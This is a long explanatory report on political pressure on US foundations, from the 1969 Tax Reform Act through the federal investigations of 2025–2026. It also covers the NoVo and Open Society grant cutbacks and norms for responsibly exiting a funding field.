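Stanley Katz, a historian of philanthropy at Princeton, thought the 1969 Act made the major foundations more cautious. He wrote that after it they became "ostentatiously careful about taking strong positions on matters of political contention." Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969* quotes this judgment and disputes it.

Ford's record in the 1970s fits this poorly. Under Bundy it increased its funding of antipoverty and social justice groups. In 1978 he urged his colleagues not to "shy away from controversial activity" and wrote that the troubles of 1969 "were not all that bad." Pifer said in the late 1990s that he would find it hard to claim that foundations were still suffering from the Act. Both men had some reason to play down the damage, since it happened while they were in charge. Seven years after the Act, another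 foundation veteran, Wadsworth, wrote in *Private Foundations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969* that no one really knew its total effects, though he thought it discouraged people from creating foundations.

The strongest evidence for Katz's view comes from 2003. Berresford had joined Ford in 1970, just after the Act, and people close to her told The Nation that she thought of 1969 when Nadler and the newspapers attacked. She also faced a bill in Congress that would have stopped foundations from counting their administrative costs toward the 5 percent payout. The Forward's *Senate Critic Undeterred by Ford Apology* reported that Ford was leading the coalition against the bill, which could have increased foundations' payments to charities by as much as $4.3 billion a year. The foundations defeated the provision, and Santorum and Grassley never held their hearings. Nadler took credit for that,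 saying his agreement with Ford had "cut the ground out from under them." Pablo Eisenberg, who had also criticized ACORN's funders for leaving, thought Ford had given in unnecessarily.

So the memory of 1969 probably influenced an important decision 34 years later. This doesn't show that foundations avoided controversy throughout those years. Testing that broader claim would require comparing their giving to contentious causes before and after 1969, and nobody in this dispute offers those figures.

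### The case for scrutiny

Patman's complaints about family foundations were not partisan, and the payout rule addressed a real problem. A donor could take a tax deduction for money that then sat in a foundation for years, doing little for charity. The restriction on voter registration is also defensible, since Cleveland's voters had no say over a foundation that may have tipped their election.

In 2003 Nadler complained that Ford seemed to have made "no effort to monitor the grantees." The audit of LAW shows that he exaggerated, because Ford and other donors had found the misuse of money before any reporter wrote about it. But two years after Durban, Ford admitted that it had not known what its grantees were doing there. It then hired the accounting firm KPMG to help it choose which grantees to audit, beginning in the Middle East, and offered the method to other donors. Ford might eventually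 have done this without Black's series, though at first it saw no need for change.

Ford could have made all of these improvements without the new clause. An audit can show whether a grantee spent the money as agreed, and a program officer can learn about a grantee's work by attending a conference or reading its publications. A grantee's promise not to promote bigotry gave Ford neither kind of information. Ford also gave the Anti-Defamation League, which had criticized it in 2003, $361,000 in 2004 and another $1.1 million in 2006 for an anti-prejudice program. The grants fit Berresford's pledge to address antisemitism, but other critics could reasonably have concluded that attacking a foundation could win its attention and perhaps its money.

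## Federal pressure on US foundations, 2025–2026

The earlier attacks on the Ford Foundation came from members of Congress. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, most of the pressure on foundations has come from his administration, which controls the agencies that can investigate a foundation, prosecute it or challenge its tax exemption. Many of its actions have been orders to plan or open investigations, so foundations have had to decide how to behave long before any court rules on their conduct.

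### What the government did and what it threatened

The table separates the steps officials took from the consequences they threatened. It draws on *Hide or Speak* by Maulbeck and Armey (2026) and the Associated Press' *George Soros' foundations pledge $300M for US democracy amid attacks on nonprofits* (2026). *Hide or Speak* is a report for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), which urges foundations to give more to marginalized communities.

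| Date | What officials did | What they threatened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump ordered agencies to propose investigations of diversity programs | Civil rights investigations of large organizations, including foundations with assets of $500 million or more |
| May 2025 | The House of Representatives passed a higher tax on large foundations | A rate of up to 10 percent on investment income; the Senate dropped it |
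| June 2025 | A House committee wrote to more than 200 nonprofits about their work with migrants | Further investigation |
| By September 2025 | The Justice Department told federal prosecutors to investigate the Open Society Foundations | Charges of supporting terrorism |
| September 2025 | Trump directed terrorism task forces to investigate nonprofits and their funders | Prosecution and loss of tax exemption |
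| December 2025 | The attorney general ordered investigations of nonprofits that support antifa, a loose far-left movement | Prosecution |

The January order asked each agency to name up to nine potential investigations. Possible targets included foundations, publicly traded companies and wealthy universities. The order did not accuse any particular foundation of breaking the law, so a foundation with $600 million in assets and a scholarship for Black students had to guess whether an agency would list it.

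The tax proposal was more definite. Private foundations have paid a tax on their net investment income since 1969, and the rate is now 1.39 percent. The House bill would have set higher rates for larger foundations, up to 10 percent for those with at least $5 billion in assets. A foundation with $900 million of investment income, a plausible figure for one of Ford's size, would have owed $90 million a year instead of about $12.5 million. The Senate removed the increase before Trump signed the tax law in July 2025.

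The Open Society Foundations, investor George Soros's network, faced the most direct threat. In its directive, the Justice Department told prosecutors to look into the foundation and mentioned "the material support of terrorism", a serious federal crime, but such an instruction is several steps short of a charge. When the Associated Press asked in May 2026 whether the department was investigating Open Society, a spokesperson replied that it does not comment on investigations. Grantees and other funders therefore could not tell how much danger the foundation was in.

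Trump's September memorandum covered many more organizations. It linked domestic terrorism to "extremism on migration, race, and gender" (quoted in Maulbeck and Armey), a phrase that could describe opinions as well as violent acts. It also told the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group was financing political violence.

One investigation of a wealthy donor, rather than a private foundation, seems to have gone further. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, reported for Fox News that a Manhattan grand jury had issued subpoenas over alleged financial crimes by Singham, who has funded left-wing groups. Nomani relied on unnamed sources and did not report any charges.

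Members of Congress allied with Trump asked the IRS and the Justice Department to investigate nonprofits that they accused of supporting terrorism or illegal immigration. eJewishPhilanthropy's *For Jewish funders, a sense of ‘political homelessness’* (2026) describes "a wave of congressional investigations into nonprofits". A nonprofit may refuse a request in a committee's letter, but the committee can then issue a subpoena, which legally requires the recipient to hand over records or testify. Answering even a voluntary request can take a small group weeks of staff time and require it to pay a lawyer.

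### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 3, 2026, elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on Associated Press race calls. Republicans keep control of committees until the new Congress meets in January. The House changes hands on January 3, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026).

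From then on, Republican committee chairs will no longer be able to subpoena nonprofits, though they can still send letters as members of the minority. Republicans will also need Democratic votes to pass a bill, so a foundation tax like the one in 2025 would need support from both parties.

The president's orders and memorandum remain in force unless he withdraws them or a court blocks them, and the Justice Department still answers to him. Democrats could pass a bill to protect funders, but Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". They may have more effect through oversight. According to NPR, they have said they might investigate the Justice Department's independence, and a committee that did so could demand the records behind the Open Society directive.

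Some donors may face new questions from Democrats. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), published just before the election, predicted that Democrats would focus on companies' dealings with the administration. But they had already begun asking about donations to Trump's presidential library foundation and to the organization supporting the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. Andrés Spokoiny, head of the Jewish Funders Network, told eJewishPhilanthropy that he saw threats to philanthropic freedom from both left and right.

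### The case for scrutiny

The administration presented its January order as enforcement of civil rights law, and courts have supported part of that argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, and its foundation from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably violated an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts. A foundation that restricts applications by race therefore runs a real legal risk, whoever is president. The same reasoning does not apply to a foundation that pays for research on racial inequality or supports a civil rights group that serves everyone.

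The administration argues that organized campaigns of political violence need money, which may pass through several organizations before anyone spends it on a crime. Public tax filings often do not show how the money was finally used, and prosecutors can obtain bank records that journalists cannot. Foundations can also be poorly informed about their grantees, as Ford admitted after the Durban conference. Knowingly paying for violence is a crime regardless of the cause. But because the Justice Department would not discuss Open Society, outsiders cannot tell whether it had evidence when it issued the directive or was hoping to find some.

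The House committee had a more ordinary reason for writing to the 200 nonprofits, since many of them had received federal money for services to migrants. Congress is entitled to ask how a charity spent public funds, and the GAO found that agencies had missed ACORN's poor record-keeping, which suggests that agencies do not always check carefully enough. A committee has less reason to examine grants that a foundation made from its own endowment.

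Some critics on the left think endowments deserve scrutiny too, because donors received tax deductions for them. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Gilded Giving 2026* that taxpayers subsidize up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives to charity. Their organization, the Institute for Policy Studies, is a progressive research group that accuses the largest donors of deferring to Trump. The tax argument supports general rules on how much foundations must pay out and disclose, but not choosing which foundations to investigate based on their grantees' opinions.

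### What foundation leaders told researchers

The Center for Effective Philanthropy ran the largest survey of foundations' reactions, reported in *A Sector in Crisis* (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, January 2026). It invited the leaders of 763 eligible US foundations that each gave at least $5 million a year, and 227 completed the survey between August 25 and September 24, 2025, a response rate of 30 percent. It also interviewed 31 foundation leaders.

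Fifty-five percent of the leaders said that federal actions in 2025 had harmed their foundation's progress toward its goals. Only 9 percent saw a significant risk to their foundation's ability to operate freely, and 11 percent reported backlash against its mission. When asked about specific worries, 46 percent chose legal risks, 35 percent chose reputational risks, and 14 percent feared that the government could force their foundation to close.

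The 9 percent figure, about 20 foundations, does not show that few foundations were intimidated. A foundation might report little risk because it had already stopped funding anything that could attract attention. The 536 leaders who did not complete the survey could also differ from those who did, and cautious leaders may have been the least willing to answer questions about politics.

Maulbeck and Armey studied a narrower group. They started with a list of the 1,000 largest US private and community foundations, kept those that gave more than 10 percent of their money to underserved communities, and chose 233. Only 41 people responded to an anonymous, encrypted survey between July and September 2025, and eight took part in interviews between September and December. All but one respondent (nearly 98 percent) agreed that the country faced a constitutional crisis. The researchers acknowledge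 that progressive funders, and those who already liked NCRP, were more likely to take part.

The answers still show how progressive funders acted when they were worried. About 93 percent had consulted lawyers about protecting their institution or were considering it. About 32 percent said that fear of legal or political targeting of funders was delaying or preventing action, and 34 percent said the same about fear of grantees being targeted. About 40 percent had spoken publicly against the attacks on philanthropy. The most common obstacle, at 41 percent, was uncertainty about what would work.

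Around a quarter of the foundations, about ten, had removed or changed language about diversity or equity in their own materials. Only one had asked grantees to do so, though seven more were considering it. In a survey by Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, and ABFE, a network of funders of Black communities, 15.4 percent of Black-led nonprofits said someone had advised them to avoid mentioning race.

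In an earlier review, NCRP compared what large foundations had published on their websites instead of relying on their leaders' accounts. It found that nearly 1 in 12 had made changes that looked like attempts to satisfy the administration in advance. These foundations supplied roughly a quarter of the sample's funding for marginalized communities, so the change was concentrated among large funders. Counting only the foundations would understate how many grantees had reason to worry.

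Several funders told Maulbeck and Armey that they were giving as much as before for racial equity but describing it differently. One said that the board had "not changed the dollar amount" but had changed the terms it used publicly. But a nonprofit leader told Buteau and colleagues that funders' programs for Black-led organizations and Black founders were gone. Each account is probably true of some foundations, but nobody has published figures on how common each one is.

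Foundations and nonprofits also disagreed about funders' willingness to take risks. Among foundation leaders, 69 percent rated their own institution as moderately or very effective in this area, but only 30 percent of nonprofit leaders gave their funders that rating. By September 2026 foundation leaders seemed less satisfied with themselves. The NonProfit Times' *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs* (2026) reported on a newer study by the center, in which most leaders acknowledged that foundations had not been very effective.

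### Giving more and speaking together

Some foundations responded to the pressure by spending more. In the center's survey, 64 percent of respondents had made emergency grants, 42 percent had increased unrestricted grants, and 30 percent had raised their payout above the amount planned for 2025. The median increase in payout was 2 percent of the endowment. For a foundation with $187 million in assets, the median among respondents, that would mean about $3.7 million more for grantees. The response was smaller than in 2020, when most foundations told the center they would give more than budgeted because of the pandemic.

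The Marguerite Casey Foundation, which had once stopped funding ACORN, planned to give at least $500 million over ten years. In May 2026 Open Society pledged $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, even though the administration had singled it out. "We will not be intimidated into silence," its US managing director told the Associated Press. Open Society had committed $20 million of the pledge for 2026, partly for lawsuits and the legal defense of nonprofits.

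Ford also planned to put more of its money into democratic institutions, a subject that had brought it trouble in the past. Its new president, the election law scholar Heather Gerken, announced the change in October 2026 and promised larger multiyear grants for general operations, according to the Associated Press' *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*. In 2004, Ford had responded to political pressure by adding restrictions to its grant agreements. Ford planned to describe its new programs in detail during 2027, so the size of the change is not yet clear.

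Announcements like these show that a foundation is willing to oppose the administration publicly, but they are weaker evidence about total funding. A ten-year pledge may include money the foundation would have given anyway. Other funders increased their grants without announcing it, because they feared attention or thought public statements achieved little.

Foundations have also tried to protect one another. A coalition called Unite in Advance published an open letter defending the "freedom to give" in April 2025, and another that September after news of the planned investigation of Open Society. A joint letter works like Granovetter's threshold model in reverse, since each new signature makes the next foundation a little safer because the government can't easily investigate hundreds of signatories at once. The first foundations to sign take the most risk, and those that never sign still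 get some of the protection.

Hundreds fewer foundations signed the September letter than the April one. Fear is a natural explanation, since the second letter came after the government had threatened Open Society with terrorism charges. But some foundations may have objected to the wording, or not wanted to be associated with Open Society for other reasons. It is impossible to tell from the number of signatures alone how much each motive mattered.

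Several funders told Maulbeck and Armey that the coalition had slowed the attacks on foundations, and contrasted it with the universities and law firms that had given in early. They may be right, but the administration may have had other priorities, and the funders had an obvious interest in believing that their letter worked. Stronger evidence would be officials dropping a planned action and citing the foundations' resistance, or internal records showing that the resistance influenced them.

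Maulbeck and Armey criticize the coalition for defending foundations more energetically than the nonprofits they fund. The center's survey partly supports this criticism. About 40 of the 227 foundations had started helping grantees with legal support, while consulting a lawyer was the most common step foundations took to reduce their own risk. A foundation may help a grantee more by paying for its lawyer than by signing a letter, particularly if the grantee has just lost its federal money.

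### Why a chilling effect is hard to measure

Measuring a chilling effect requires knowing which lawful grants foundations would have made if they had not been afraid. Surveys are a poor way to find out because leaders may misreport their reasons. A leader who dropped an immigrant rights group out of fear may call the decision strategic, even in an anonymous answer, while one who strongly opposes Trump may blame him for a cut the foundation was already considering.

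When a foundation quietly declines to renew a grant, it leaves little trace, and cautious nonprofits are leaving less written evidence too. In the center's survey of nonprofits, 14 percent had moved some communications from writing to speech, and 13 percent had adopted or revised policies on which documents to keep.

Foundations' tax returns list the grants they paid, but the returns become public months or years after the payments. A foundation that uses the calendar year had until May 2026 to file its return for 2025, or until November with an extension. Its grants for 2026 may not become public until late 2027 or after. Multiyear grants add to the delay. If a foundation approved a three-year grant in 2024 and privately decided in 2025 not to renew it, payments would continue through 2026 and first be missing in 2027.

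Keyword searches of these returns could mislead. If a foundation renames a "racial equity" grant "community opportunity" and pays the same group the same amount, a search for the old term will wrongly suggest a cut. Unrestricted grants cause a similar problem, since the return may list their purpose only as general support. Researchers should therefore track recipients by tax identification number. That won't work for money that passes through an intermediary, which may not disclose which donor funded which grant.

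A better test would compare similar grantees before and after January 2025. Suppose a group of foundations used to renew 70% of their grants to immigrant rights groups and 70% of their grants to parks. If renewals fell to 50% for immigrant rights and 65% for parks, a common cause, such as a shortage of money, might explain the five-point drop that both fields shared. The further 15-point drop for immigrant rights would be an estimate of the chilling effect. This estimate could still be wrong if foundations had moved money from advocacy to food banks because federal cuts had left more people hungry.

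The January order named foundations with at least $500 million in assets, so its effect could also be estimated by comparing foundations just above that line with those just below it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if those above the line cut more grants to contentious groups, the order would be a likely cause. The comparison would miss the effect of any fear that both groups shared, and there may be too few foundations near the line for a precise estimate.

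Researchers could also ask about fear more indirectly, using a list experiment. They would give half the respondents four ordinary reasons for ending a grant and ask how many applied to them, but not which. The other half would see the same four reasons plus "fear of government retaliation". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, researchers could infer that about 30 percent of the second group counted the extra reason, without any individual having admitted to it. The method needs many respondents. With 227 foundations, and answers that typically varied by about one item, the margin of error would be roughly 26 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a small chilling effect from none.

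## Strategy resets at the NoVo and Open Society foundations

Foundations also drop grantees that nobody has accused of anything. In 2020 the NoVo Foundation closed its program against gender violence, and in 2021 the Open Society Foundations began withdrawing from whole areas of work. Neither foundation blamed its grantees' performance. NoVo acted suddenly and explained little. Open Society planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on final grants, but it took until 2025 to finish its changes.

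### NoVo's announcement in May 2020

Peter Buffett, a son of the investor Warren Buffett, runs NoVo with his wife, Jennifer. Warren Buffett provides most of the foundation's money through annual gifts of shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Between 2016 and 2018, NoVo supplied 17 percent of US funding for women's rights and services, according to Inside Philanthropy's *“Heartbroken and Stunned.” NoVo’s Program Upheaval Sows Anger and Uncertainty*.

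On May 11, 2020, the Buffetts told NoVo's partners by email that the foundation's three-person team on adolescent girls' rights was leaving. NoVo would honor its existing commitments, but new grants would last only one year. The Buffetts cited the stock market and a "deep reflection" that had begun before the pandemic. In a related blog post, Peter Buffett wrote that NoVo would have to review every grant.

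Eight days later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *NoVo Fund, Led by a Buffett Son, Criticized* (2020) gave a fuller account. NoVo had laid off half of its roughly 36 employees. It was ending its program on violence against girls and women and planned to move its program on adolescent girls to a separate organization. The Chronicle's *New Campaigns Seek to Generate More Than $1 Billion* (2020) later reported that the two programs together had more than $170 million in grant commitments.

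Buffett told the Chronicle that money was only part of the reason, and described a "philosophical shift" that had begun more than a year earlier. He still wanted to fight patriarchy and white supremacy, but thought it equally important to build alternatives such as local farms, food co-ops and worker-owned businesses. Pamela Shifman, the executive director who had led much of NoVo's work on women and girls, left in the fall of 2019 after she and Buffett disagreed about its direction. Weeks before she left, NoVo had abandoned a plan to turn a former women's prison in Manhattan into a center for women's groups, after spending more than $25 million on it. Grantees could see that something was changing, but NoVo had not told them how it would affect their grants.

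Alicia Sanchez Gill, whose Emergent Fund had received a NoVo grant in 2018, called the decision "reprehensible". The activist Alicia Garza, who had led three organizations that NoVo funded, said she could not get answers about its plans. Other grantees would speak only anonymously because they hoped for more money. Buffett admitted that NoVo could have explained itself better and promised to wind down its grants responsibly. Months later, grantees were still waiting for a plan for final grants, according to NCRP's *The foundation’s decision is the latest example of philanthropy abandoning Black women*. NCRP was also a NoVo grantee, so it took some risk by criticizing the foundation publicly.

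### Did NoVo run short of money?

Buffett had good reason to worry about money that May, because Berkshire's shares had lost a quarter of their value since January and NoVo had paid out more than it received in each of the previous two years. ProPublica's *Novo Foundation*, a page of data from the foundation's tax filings, shows what happened next. The figures are in millions of dollars, and disbursements include grants and some running costs.

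| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 181.6 | 276.5 | 660.7 |
| 2019 | 192.8 | 273.0 | 593.6 |
| 2020 | 154.6 | 227.2 | 453.2 |
| 2021 | 223.2 | 253.0 | 446.8 |
| 2022 | 308.5 | 222.4 | 545.4 |
| 2023 | 356.1 | 199.4 | 719.3 |
| 2024 | 426.0 | 252.5 | 937.8 |

Contributions to NoVo fell by 20 percent in 2020 but were above their 2019 level in 2021. By 2022 they were double their 2020 level, yet groups working against gender violence were still coping with the loss of NoVo's grants. A shortage of money probably explains why NoVo cut grants so suddenly, but it can't explain why the cuts lasted, whereas Buffett's change of mind can.

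NoVo also seems to have given less in 2020 than Buffett said it would. He told the Chronicle to expect about $270 million in grants, up from $248 million in each of the two years before. GrantExec's *Novo Foundation*, a database entry that labels filings a year or more late, lists $208 million in grants alongside the assets NoVo reported for 2020. NoVo might have promised more than it paid that year, but its liabilities fell by $112 million. If these were mostly unpaid grants, as is common at foundations, NoVo was paying off old promises faster than it made new ones.

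### Where the money went

The Buffetts live near Kingston, a small city in New York's Hudson Valley, and critics accused them of retreating to causes close to home. NoVo spent more than $39 million in the Kingston area in 2023, when the city government's budget was about $50 million, according to Hudson Valley One's *NoVo Foundation spent $39M+ on Kingston area in 2023* (2025). Of NoVo's spending, $13.8 million went to a farm and training center that it had created.

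But local giving was already large before the reset. NoVo made $55 million in grants in the Hudson Valley in 2018 and just over $46 million in 2022, according to Hudson Valley One's *Peter Buffet's NoVo Foundation, serial Hudson Valley nonprofit funder, to get $144M* (2024). The two figures may cover different areas, but they show no increase that would suggest Kingston absorbed the money from the closed program.

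More of the money seems to have stayed in the foundation. From 2021 to 2024, NoVo received about $1.31 billion in contributions and disbursed about $927 million. A foundation may have good reasons to save, especially when its income depends on one elderly donor. Still, grantees who were told in 2020 that the stock market had forced NoVo to cut back could fairly have asked for another explanation a few years later.

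The girls' program fared much better than the one on violence. In August 2020, NoVo moved it to the Tides Foundation, which took over more than 200 grantees, according to Tides' *Championing Girls and Young Women of Color via the Advancing Girls Portfolio*. NoVo kept funding the program, and NoVo's largest grant in 2022 was $24.4 million to the new fund at Tides. Tides' *Advancing Girls Fund* reports $124 million in grants since 2021.

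### NoVo's former grantees

Day One, a New York nonprofit that works against dating abuse, lost its largest source of funding and of unrestricted money. Its director, Nilva, wrote in *The Loss of NoVo’s Unrestricted Funds Was Especially Damaging* (2022) that the group relied heavily on government grants, which came with restrictions and burdensome reporting requirements.

*Nonprofits Fighting Gender Violence Have Struggled Since Losing Buffetts' Funding* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022) quotes the director of the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, who said the group avoided layoffs only "by the skin of our teeth" and left jobs unfilled. Two employees of Sanctuary for Families, a New York charity, wrote the article. NoVo had been Sanctuary's largest foundation supporter for more than a decade, and losing that support led Sanctuary to cut staff in programs for trafficking survivors.

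Tax filings show the two smaller groups' total revenue, in millions of dollars, as reported in ProPublica's *Day One New York Inc* and *Chicago Alliance Against Sexualexploitation*. Day One's financial year ends in September.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day One | 3.13 | 3.56 | 3.75 | 3.83 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Chicago Alliance | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.07 | 2.35 | 3.21 |

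Day One's revenue rose every year, so other income more than replaced NoVo's grants. Nilva's complaint was partly about the kind of money Day One lost. A government contract for legal services may not cover a new database or an experiment in prevention, which an unrestricted grant can. The Chicago group's revenue fell by 21 percent in 2022, and it ran deficits that year and the next. It's hard to say how much of this NoVo caused, because the filings don't show the size of its grants and pandemic relief was running out at many charities.

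Sanctuary states that NoVo had supplied 96 percent of all US funding for work on preventing gender violence. That figure can't include government money, since Day One received so much of it. Even if it covers only foundation grants, it means NoVo's grantees had few other foundations to ask for money, and many of them were asking at the same time.

### Open Society's restructuring, 2021–2025

George Soros's Open Society Foundations spent about $1.2 billion a year. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Society Under Threat* lists the problems the network needed to fix by 2021: it had 44 offices and projects in 120 countries, running costs took a quarter of its budget, and more than half of its grants lasted less than a year. Its median grant in 2019 was $86,000, compared with $200,000 at the Ford Foundation, according to Devex's *22 in 2022 Open Society Foundations*.

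In 2021 Open Society announced that it would cut about 180 jobs and combine programs. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article about how foundations end their grants, reports that it expected to spend $400 million on tie-off grants, which offered up to 18 months of support. That was a third of Open Society's annual spending. Inside Philanthropy's *Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring* gives a lower figure of $200 million, which the foundation had recommended after reviewing its global work. The figures may come from different stages of planning.

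Open Society set up a unit to close out relationships with the grantees it was leaving, and gave them more time to spend their final grants. Devex's *Global LGBTQ orgs lose out in Open Society's restructuring* reported that a critic worried about LGBTQ groups losing money agreed the foundation had got some things right. But staff complained that they hadn't been consulted enough, and groups working on public health and refugees said they were losing money when the need was greatest. A New York Times report, quoted in Devex's *Open Society Foundations readies for next phase of reorganization*, said the news had "stunned" some grantees.

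A second round of cuts followed a change of leadership. Soros's son Alexander became board chair in December 2022. The following July, Open Society said it would lay off at least 40 percent of its staff (Inside Philanthropy's *More Cuts at Open Society Foundations* (2023)). It also limited new grants until February 2024. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in an article carried by The Independent, that the pause would not affect current grantees. But a group whose grant ran out that fall could have waited months to learn whether it would get another.

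Open Society called the restructuring complete in July 2024, when it pledged $400 million over eight years for green jobs (ABC News' *Soros' Open Society Foundations say their restructuring is complete*). Its president, Binaifer Nowrojee, told Devex in April 2025 that the transformation was complete. Staff had fallen from around 2,000 to 500, and offices from about 40 to 13 (Devex's *OSF’s new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding*). Earlier reports put the staff at 1,170 and then 800, so the 180 job cuts announced in 2021 were a small part of the total. Open Society's more recent spending announcements include a $300 million pledge for the United States in May 2026.

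The Legal Action Center, which works on criminal justice and drug policy, lost about $350,000 a year from Open Society, or about 5 percent of its budget. Its head, Paul Samuels, told the New York Times that the money would be hard to replace. The next year the billionaire MacKenzie Scott gave the center $8 million in unrestricted money, more than 22 times the annual funding it had lost. Samuels was the only nonprofit leader the Times story quoted by name. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* suggests that this may have brought him to Scott's attention, so other grantees could not count on a similar gift.

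### How the two exits compare

| | NoVo | Open Society |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Little warning before the May 2020 email | Up to 18 months of support after the 2021 announcement, then more cuts |
| Final grants | Honored existing commitments, with no published plan for more | Planned $200 million to $400 million |
| Openness about reasons | First stressed the stock market, then a change in philosophy | Explained the new structure, but gave few details of its priorities |
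| Grantees' dependence | Dominated foundation funding against gender violence; Day One's largest funder | About 5 percent of the Legal Action Center's budget |

Open Society did better on money, since a group with 18 months of support can look for new donors before it has to lay anyone off. Its record on certainty is worse than the size of its grants suggests, because groups that survived the 2021 cuts had to worry again in 2023. In late 2024, Nowrojee was still reassuring human rights groups that Open Society would fund their field (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Soros's Open Society Foundations Say They Remain Focused on Human Rights*).

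The differences between these grantees probably stem as much from how heavily each depended on one funder as from how either foundation acted. Day One lost its largest funder, while the Legal Action Center lost a twentieth of its budget. The magazine Pacific Standard was an extreme case, relying almost entirely on SAGE Publishing and its owner for a $3.5 million budget. Its editor said they had repeatedly told him the magazine was exceeding expectations. In August 2019 SAGE said it needed the money for its core business, and the magazine closed nine days after the announcement.

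These examples also overrepresent groups that survived. Groups that closed don't write letters to the editor or file new tax returns, so the worst effects of both resets may be missing from this evidence.

### Why foundations reset

New leaders are a common cause of strategy resets. Within about a year of taking over the MacArthur Foundation in 2014, Julia Stasch had decided to end its programs on housing, conservation, juvenile justice and reproductive health. MacArthur's spending didn't shrink, so lack of money was not the reason. Devex credits Alexander Soros with driving the restructuring at Open Society, but it began more than a year before he became chair, so he seems to have deepened a change that others had started.

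A donor's interests can also change while the donor stays in charge, as Buffett's did. No grantee could have prevented this by doing better work, because he was no longer interested in the kind of work they did.

Some foundations want results they can measure. In 2023, Open Society's president promised longer grants tied to "clear, measurable goals", and MacArthur moved its money into a few time-limited "big bets". A group that trains 200 lawyers a year can more easily show progress toward such goals than one that spends a decade changing attitudes to domestic violence. The second group may lose its funding even if its work is just as valuable.

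A foundation whose assets fall has to make cuts, but it still chooses which grants to end. When NoVo's income fell by a fifth, it could have trimmed every program by a fifth, but it closed one program instead. One way to test whether falling assets explain such a cut is to check whether the foundation restores the money when its assets recover.

Foundations can also describe legal or political worries as strategy. Open Society's enemies had been attacking it for years, and it had closed its office in Hungary under pressure from Viktor Orbán's government. But Open Society began its restructuring in 2021 and declared it complete before the Justice Department's directive became public in September 2025, so fear of that investigation cannot explain the earlier cuts.

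### The defense of changing course

A foundation that keeps funding the same work can't spend that money where it would do more good. Suppose a foundation spends $1 million a year on a clinic that treats 1,000 patients, and the same sum would treat 3,000 in a region without clinics. If it keeps funding the clinic, 2,000 fewer patients are treated each year. The clinic's patients will protest if it closes, but the people who would have been treated elsewhere don't know that they missed out. Public criticism of resets is therefore likely to understate their benefits.

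If the first clinic closes a year before the second opens, the foundation gives up 1,000 treatments before it gains any. One move can still be worth it six months after the second clinic opens, but a foundation that changes direction every two years may spend much of its money closing and opening clinics.

A permanent claim to funding would also make foundations slow to take on new grantees. A foundation that pays out 5 percent of its assets each year needs $10 million in assets to give one group $500,000 a year indefinitely. A three-year grant at the same rate costs $1.5 million. If every first grant carried a lasting obligation, the foundation would have to commit nearly seven times as much money to each new group, and program officers would have good reason to choose established groups instead.

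NoVo's critics rarely blamed the foundations that had never funded work against gender violence. But Kaethe Morris Hoffer, the Chicago Alliance's director, said it was "not NoVo's fault" that the foundation was almost alone in supporting groups like hers. If foundations get more criticism for leaving a neglected field than for never funding it, they will have a reason to avoid such fields.

Buffett added that it was "about time other people ponied up". His exit might have drawn in donors who had assumed that NoVo was already giving the field enough. Within six months, three campaigns for women and girls had set out to raise more than $1 billion in total. By October 2020 they had commitments of about $86 million, roughly half of what NoVo's two programs had held, and much of it was for purposes such as science clubs or economic security. In 2022 Sanctuary still described a severe shortage.

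The defense is stronger for Open Society than for NoVo. Open Society's grants of under a year and running costs of a quarter of its budget were real problems. Longer grants and a smaller staff could solve them, though a critic could ask for evidence that they have. NoVo's case is harder to judge because the money it saved and holds in reserve has not yet gone to a better use. Rajasvini Bhansali, who led a network of progressive donors, accepted that Buffett could do what he liked with his money but said he was still accountable to others. Buffett could have met part of that obligation in May 2020 by telling each grantee whether to expect another grant, and he would still have been free to say no.

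## What a responsible exit requires, and the evidence for it

A foundation that is free to stop funding a group still has to decide when to tell it, how long to keep paying and what to leave behind. NoVo gave its grantees little warning, while Open Society offered up to 18 months of support. Foundation staff have written a good deal of mostly consistent advice on how to leave well, but hardly anyone has tested it.

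### The norms in practice

Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, proposed a framework with seven elements. The three led work on learning at different foundations, and they drew on earlier literature, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and nonprofit leaders, and their own experience. They summarized the elements a year later in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026):

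| Element | What it asks of the funder |
|---|---|
| A responsible entrance | Tell grantees at the start why the foundation is funding the field and what would make it leave |
| A clear exit strategy | Write a flexible plan with a timeline, and work out which grantees the loss will hurt most |
| Clear and frequent communication | Keep everyone informed, and let grantees ask questions and give their views |
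| Equitable relationships | Build trust early, and manage the funder's power over its grantees |
| Sustainability and long-term support | Strengthen grantees throughout, and reduce funding over at least a year where possible |
| Internal infrastructure | Involve program, communications, evaluation and finance staff |
| Learning and sharing | Record what the work achieved and publish the lessons |

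Deciding early is the hardest of these norms to follow. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2017), by Barbara Kibbe of the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, draws on interviews with 19 people from foundations, grantees, intermediaries and consultancies about more than a dozen exits. (The later Inside Philanthropy article on Open Society has the same title.) Nearly all the interviewees said a foundation should plan its exit when it enters a field, but virtually none of the funders had done so.

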